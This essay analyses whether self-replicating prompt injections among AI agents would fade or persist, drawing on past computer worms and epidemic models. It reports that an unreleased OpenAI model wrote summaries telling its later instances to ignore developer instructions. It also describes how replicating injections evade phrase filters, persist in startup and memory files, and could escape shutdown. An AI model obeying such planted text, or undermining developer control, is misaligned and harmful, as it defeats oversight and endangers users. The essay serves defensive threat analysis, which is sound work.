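Filtering worked against Slammer because every packet looked alike and little else used the same port. Instructions written in ordinary language have no fixed form. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), warned in December 2025 against filters that block known phrases, because an attacker can reword the phrases endlessly. A second model could do the screening, but Red Hat's *Beyond guardrails* explains that attackers can hide an instruction in a puzzle or role-play that only the more capable main model can decode. A screening model as capable as the main one would make every request slower and more expensive. Comparing what an agent writes with what it has just read might work better, since a text that copies itself has to appear in both, though rewording would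 make the copy harder to detect.

WannaCry's kill switch was part of the worm's own code, so one domain registration stopped copies around the world. A provider that wants to suspend infected accounts first has to work out which ones they are, and they belong to customers who have done nothing wrong and may depend on their agents. Help Net Security's *Your AI agent's system prompt is not a security control* (2026) summarises guidance from Amazon's cloud division and the SANS Institute, which trains security staff. The guidance advises companies to revoke an agent's credentials, suspend its sessions and block its outgoing traffic all at once. This stops the agent but leaves the planted text in its files, so the agent may read it again when somebody restores the account.

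Clearing a session has the same weakness. The OpenClaw worm survived every restart because it was stored in a startup file. Text can also pass from one session to the next without an attacker. Хакер's *OpenAI раскрыла еще шесть случаев проблемного поведения своих моделей* (2026) reports that an unreleased OpenAI model put instructions for its later instances in 27 automatic conversation summaries. One told them to ignore any further instructions from developers. A session that starts from such a summary starts with those instructions in it, though nothing suggests that they reached anyone else's agent.

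When people replaced an infected computer, the new one usually came with a clean disk. Retiring an AI model removes the host but leaves the files it worked with, and the next model may read them. Retirement therefore ends an infection only if the new model resists the infectious text in those files or somebody deletes it.

### Whether prompt injection can be patched

David C mainly argues that prompt injection differs from SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into an ordinary web form. Programmers could eventually fix that flaw at its root because a database can keep commands separate from data. A language model only predicts the next piece of text and has no such boundary. David C concludes that prompt injection may never be fully mitigated, and that designers should limit what a model can do if an injection succeeds.

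OpenAI said something similar two weeks later, although it sells agents and would gain from a more reassuring message. It wrote that prompt injection was "unlikely ever to be fully 'solved'". In June 2026 Ariel Fogel, a contributor to the software security project OWASP, still called it an unsolved architectural problem, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* (2026).

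Some designs try to restore the missing boundary outside the model. In Google DeepMind's CaMeL, the model proposes an action, and a separate program applies fixed rules to allow or block it. However, SC Media's *Operating inside the lethal trifecta* reports that no mainstream agent software uses this design. It also cites a study that tested 12 other defences, and human attackers got past all of them.

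An outbreak can end without a perfect fix, though, because the reproduction number R only has to fall below 1. Developers have made models measurably harder to attack. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes an internal model that the company trained to attack its other models. This model succeeded against GPT-5.1 in 84 percent of test scenarios, compared with 13 percent for human testers. OpenAI then used its attacks to train GPT-5.6. One class of direct attack worked more than 95 percent of the time on GPT-5.1 but less than 10 percent of the time on GPT-5.6 Sol.

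The share of injections that still succeed can be used to estimate roughly how many agents a replicator would have to reach. The Decoder's *OpenAI is now using AI to attack its own AI* reports that about 3.8 percent of stronger injections still succeed against GPT-5.6 Sol. If a replicator did equally well, R would exceed 1 only if each infected agent reached more than 26 uninfected ones before somebody removed it. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) cites an outside analysis of OpenAI's figures for the newer GPT-6 Sol, which found that about 2.9 percent of injections hidden in material the agent reads succeed. At that rate, each infected agent would have to reach at least 35 others. In the OpenClaw tests, 73 percent of agents passed the worm on, so reaching two would be enough.

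These figures are not directly comparable. The OpenClaw worm had up to three attempts at each agent, and a replicator that can keep trying would infect more agents than the success rate per attempt suggests. But a replicator's text has to make the agent copy it as well as obey it, which most test attacks do not require. The two low rates come from OpenAI's own testing or from analysis of it, and a determined outsider might find attacks that the company missed.

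OpenAI has started training its models specifically to resist prompt injections that copy themselves. CBINEWS's *AI版蠕虫攻击现身* (2026) reports that in June the company found injections that made its models repeat them in their own output. In the simplest example, an email asked the assistant to quote the whole message in its reply, which carried the instructions to the next reader. Others spread through files or messages on Slack, a workplace chat service. The vulnerable models were GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.5, and OpenAI says it has seen no such attack outside its training environments. Cross (2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections*, dates the announcement to 25 September. The training applies to future models, so it is too early to tell whether it works.

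### Reasons to expect fading

The strongest reason to expect a replicator to fade is that a few companies run a large share of the hosts and can change or cut off most of them within days. These companies also measure each customer's use of their models, usually to charge for it. A replicator that copied itself as fast as the Morris worm would soon show up on someone's bill or hit a usage limit.

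Logs could reveal a replicator even earlier. David C recommends recording what an agent reads, what it writes and which tools it uses, because attackers usually need several attempts and the failed ones leave traces. But logs help only if somebody knows what to look for. Amazon and SANS advise companies to collect at least 30 days of an agent's normal activity before tuning their alarms. If a replicator arrived during that month, the company could mistake its activity for normal.

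Models also change much faster than the computers that Conficker infected. OpenAI says each GPT release since GPT-5.3 has resisted attacks better than the one before. On OpenAI's hardest test of direct injections, GPT-5.6 Sol failed one sixth as often as the company's best model from four months earlier. A text that exploits one model's weaknesses may therefore stop working within months, even if nobody has noticed the text.

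Finally, a text can become less effective as models reword it. In the OpenClaw tests by Zhang and colleagues, chains of reworded direct messages lasted an average of 3.0 steps out of a possible five, while chains that passed on a fixed skill file lasted 4.8. A replicator can avoid this by spreading in a file or through a link, but then defenders have one file to delete or one address to block.

### Reasons to expect persistence

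The arguments that a replicator would fade apply mostly to provider-run agents. An owner who downloads an open-weight model may never replace it, and no company can replace it remotely. OpenClaw owners seem to have left its sandbox switched off, so many of them will probably ignore an update too.

Startup and memory files can keep a replicator going on these machines. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* describes a search for texts that still work after a model has summarised them. Attackers outside the laboratory have begun to plant configuration files that agents reload in later sessions, according to a report by the security company Check Point quoted in SmarterArticles' *Your AI Agent Will Be Compromised* (2026). Check Point's detections of prompt injections hidden in outside material rose about fivefold between March and May 2026, to nearly 1 percent of the prompts it saw. This doesn't show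 how many of the injections tried to copy themselves.

Shared documents and code repositories are harder to deal with because a search for infected agents would miss them. If an owner clears an agent's memory and the agent later reopens the document that infected it, it could catch the replicator again, much as cleaned computers caught Conficker from USB sticks. Even if R is below 1 and every agent is clean, such a document could start a new outbreak whenever a susceptible agent opens it.

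Rewording can harm a replicator, but it can also help, because a filter that recognises one version of a text may miss the next. The infected agent's own model does the rewriting, at no cost to the attacker. This helps only if the reworded text still persuades other agents. Most of the OpenClaw worm's reworded messages did, so a filter that relied on exact wording would have been of little use.

### What a simple projection suggests

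Zhang and colleagues used the SIS model, in which a cleaned host can be infected again, to project an outbreak among 40,000 OpenClaw agents. They assumed that each infected agent contacts five others per cycle and that people clean 5 percent of infected agents per cycle. Under these assumptions, the infected share settles at 95 to 97 percent, depending on which language model the agents use. If people clean half of the infected agents per cycle, the share still settles at 37 to 58 percent. At that rate of cleaning, the worm dies out only if each agent contacts one other per cycle.

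Frequent cleaning can contain the worm under the researchers' own formula, although they conclude that it cannot. The growth rate is ln(1 + k·s), where k is the number of contacts per cycle and s is the success rate. The removal rate is −ln(1 − γ), where γ is the share of infected agents cleaned per cycle. The worm dies out once removal exceeds growth. With five contacts per cycle, that means cleaning more than 67 percent of infected agents each cycle for the most resistant of the five models and 81 percent for the least. Whether anyone could do that depends on how long a cycle lasts. Cleaning two thirds of infected agents every hour would be very difficult, but doing so every month might not be.

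The projection probably also overstates the spread, because it assumes an agent's contacts are a random sample of all agents. Real agents mostly deal with the same few others, and some of those would already be infected.

### Two populations

A model with two groups shows what happens if some agents are much easier to clean than others. All its numbers are assumed.

An infected provider-run agent causes 0.5 new infections a day in its own group and stays infected for one day on average, so R is 0.5. An infected self-run agent causes only 0.05 new infections a day, but it stays infected for 50 days on average, so R is 2.5. The infected share of the self-run group settles at 1 − 1/R, or 60 percent. If there are 10,000 self-run agents, about 6,000 are infected at any time after that.

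The provider-run agents could not keep the infection going by themselves. Without new arrivals, the number infected would halve every 1.4 days. Now suppose that the 6,000 infected self-run agents together cause 10 infections a day among provider-run agents. The number of infected provider-run agents, I, settles where new infections equal removals:

10 + 0.5·I = 1·I, so I = 20.

The table shows how the steady numbers change with the average time an agent stays infected. The number of infections crossing into the provider-run group is assumed to rise and fall with the number of infected self-run agents.

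| Days infected, self-run | Days infected, provider-run | R, self-run | R, provider-run | Infected self-run agents | Infected provider-run agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 6,000 | 20 |
| 50 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 0.25 | 6,000 | 7 |
| 50 | 1.67 | 2.5 | 0.83 | 6,000 | 100 |
| 100 | 1 | 5 | 0.5 | 8,000 | 27 |
| 25 | 1 | 1.25 | 0.5 | 2,000 | 7 |
| 16.7 | 1 | 0.83 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

If the provider removes infections faster, fewer of its agents are infected at any moment, but this cannot end the outbreak, because 10 new infections still arrive each day. The outbreak ends only if self-run agents stay infected for less than 20 days on average. If the provider took more than two days to remove an infection, R would exceed 1 among its agents too, and the infection could persist there without the self-run agents.

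In this example, the replicator persists among the agents where it copies itself most slowly. An agent that infects another every 20 days produces hardly any extra traffic and adds almost nothing to the bill. The argument that heavy copying draws attention therefore doesn't apply to these agents.

Even with R below 1, the replicator could take a long time to die out. If self-run infections lasted 16.7 days, as in the last row, the number of infected self-run agents would take about two years to fall from 6,000 to one. Making agents immune would help more than cleaning them repeatedly. R would fall below 1 once 60 percent of owners had switched on a sandbox that blocked the replicator. This assumes that the sandbox works as intended, but Fogel described attacks in which an agent's own output changed the limits of its sandbox.

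The replicator would also spread slowly at first. Going from one infected self-run agent to 3,000 would take about 290 days, and the first agent's line would have a 40 percent chance of dying out early by luck. Developers release several models in that time, so if owners of self-run agents switch to the new models, the replicator could lose many of its hosts before it became common.

The model leaves out infections that pass back from provider-run to self-run agents. In principle, these could sustain an outbreak even if R were below 1 within each group. For that to happen with the values in the last row, each provider-run agent would have to infect about three self-run agents during the one day it is infected, six times as many as it infects in its own group. That seems unlikely if self-run agents are as hard to reach as assumed.

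Nobody has measured the real rates for either group. The failed attempts on Moltbook suggest that R was below 1 for self-spreading posts there in early 2026. But private messages are more likely than public posts to sustain an infection, and are harder to observe.

### Predictions about rogue AI

Most published warnings about AI that nobody can shut down concern replicators with their own weights. *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (2024), by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, describes a scenario in which AI agents run copies of themselves, earn or steal money to pay for computers, and avoid being shut down. METR saw no decisive barrier to such agents reaching large numbers. They would need chips and electricity but not access to other people's AI agents.

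Later experiments have tested parts of this scenario. The worm in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* ran its own model on stolen computers, so each infection cost the attacker nothing. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* adds that infected machines with graphics processors could run the model for copies on weaker machines, so the worm might outlast the attacker. But dividing networks into separate parts, revoking credentials, isolating infected machines and patching would still interrupt its spread.

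In October 2026, researchers at Anthropic warned that small AI models might be months away from spreading on their own through household devices. They wrote that nobody could switch off such a replicator from a central point, and that people should prepare for being unable to get rid of it, according to 444's *Az Anthropic szerint hónapokra lehetünk attól, hogy az AI önállóan terjedjen* (2026). Their test program divided itself among 15 smart televisions. Formosa Deportiva's *What are self-replicating AI worms, and why is Anthropic worried about them?* reports that they expect such a worm to last because these devices rarely get patches. They also said the worm would have to be more capable on weak devices than is possible today, but they expected that to change by the end of the year.

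The worm record supports the point about patches. Mozi, which used no AI, was still infecting routers and video recorders two years after its supposed takedown. But unlike Mozi, a program divided among 15 televisions may stop if it loses one of them. If each television had an independent 5 percent chance of going offline on a given day, all 15 would stay online through the day only 46 percent of the time. The program would need spare copies of its parts or a quick way to replace lost ones.

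Engadget's *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?* quotes two outside experts who largely agree that self-replicating models are coming. Chris Canal, whose company EquiStamp tests AI models, would have started to worry about them in the summer of 2027. Michael Bailey of Georgia Tech, who has studied worms since the early 2000s, is more critical of the research because the test network was emulated and the attack on each device was trivial. Mirai, the botnet that later attacked WannaCry's kill-switch servers, already ran on many kinds of device, though people had to adapt it to each one. Bailey expects AI to take over that work, which would make attacks cheaper but not fundamentally new.

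Michael Vermeer of the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, examined three drastic responses to a rogue AI that had spread around the world: electromagnetic pulses from high-altitude nuclear explosions, a global internet shutdown, and specialised AI that would hunt the rogue one. He considered only measures that the United States could in theory take alone and at short notice. According to Deep News' *No "Ultimate Weapon" Against AI?* (2025), he found that none of the three is reliable and that all could do enormous damage.

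These warnings mostly don't apply to a replicator without its own weights. It stops wherever the agents it uses lose access to a model, and a company can cut off that access for provider-run agents without affecting the rest of the internet. Anthropic's point about the missing off switch does apply to agents that people run themselves with open-weight models. Each owner could turn off their own agent, but somebody would have to reach all the owners, as with Conficker.

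A host-dependent replicator could also acquire its own model weights during an outbreak. An agent that can run commands on its owner's computer might download an open-weight model and run it there, if the computer is powerful enough. Cutting off the original agent would then no longer stop the replicator. No known replicator has done this.

### Fixed code and changing instructions

The six worms in the earlier comparison could not rewrite themselves, so people had to write any new versions. An AI replicator could change with each new host, which is the main reason to be careful about predicting its future from the worm record. The adaptive worm in the 2026 experiment used public security advisories to exploit three flaws disclosed after its model's training data ended.

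However, that worm had its own model. A host-dependent replicator has to get each host's model to do this kind of work, and it can adapt only as well as that model allows. Even a very capable model is of no use to it if the model refuses planted instructions, as Claude Sonnet 4.6 did in the *Mind Viruses* experiments.

An improvement must also survive copying. It is lost unless the agent that makes it includes it in the text it passes on, and the next agent may change or drop it. *Mind Viruses* selected the texts that spread best, and an outbreak could do the same, but slowly. If an infected self-run agent infects another every 20 days, a text passes through only about 14 agents in the 290 days the outbreak takes to reach 3,000 agents.

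Adaptation would make the most difference among provider-run agents. With the assumed numbers, a replicator there would have to double its infection rate or stay in each agent twice as long for R to reach 1. But developers retrain those agents' models against new attacks every few months, so the replicator's gains might not last. Among self-run agents, the replicator could persist without adapting, as long as enough owners never changed their models or settings.
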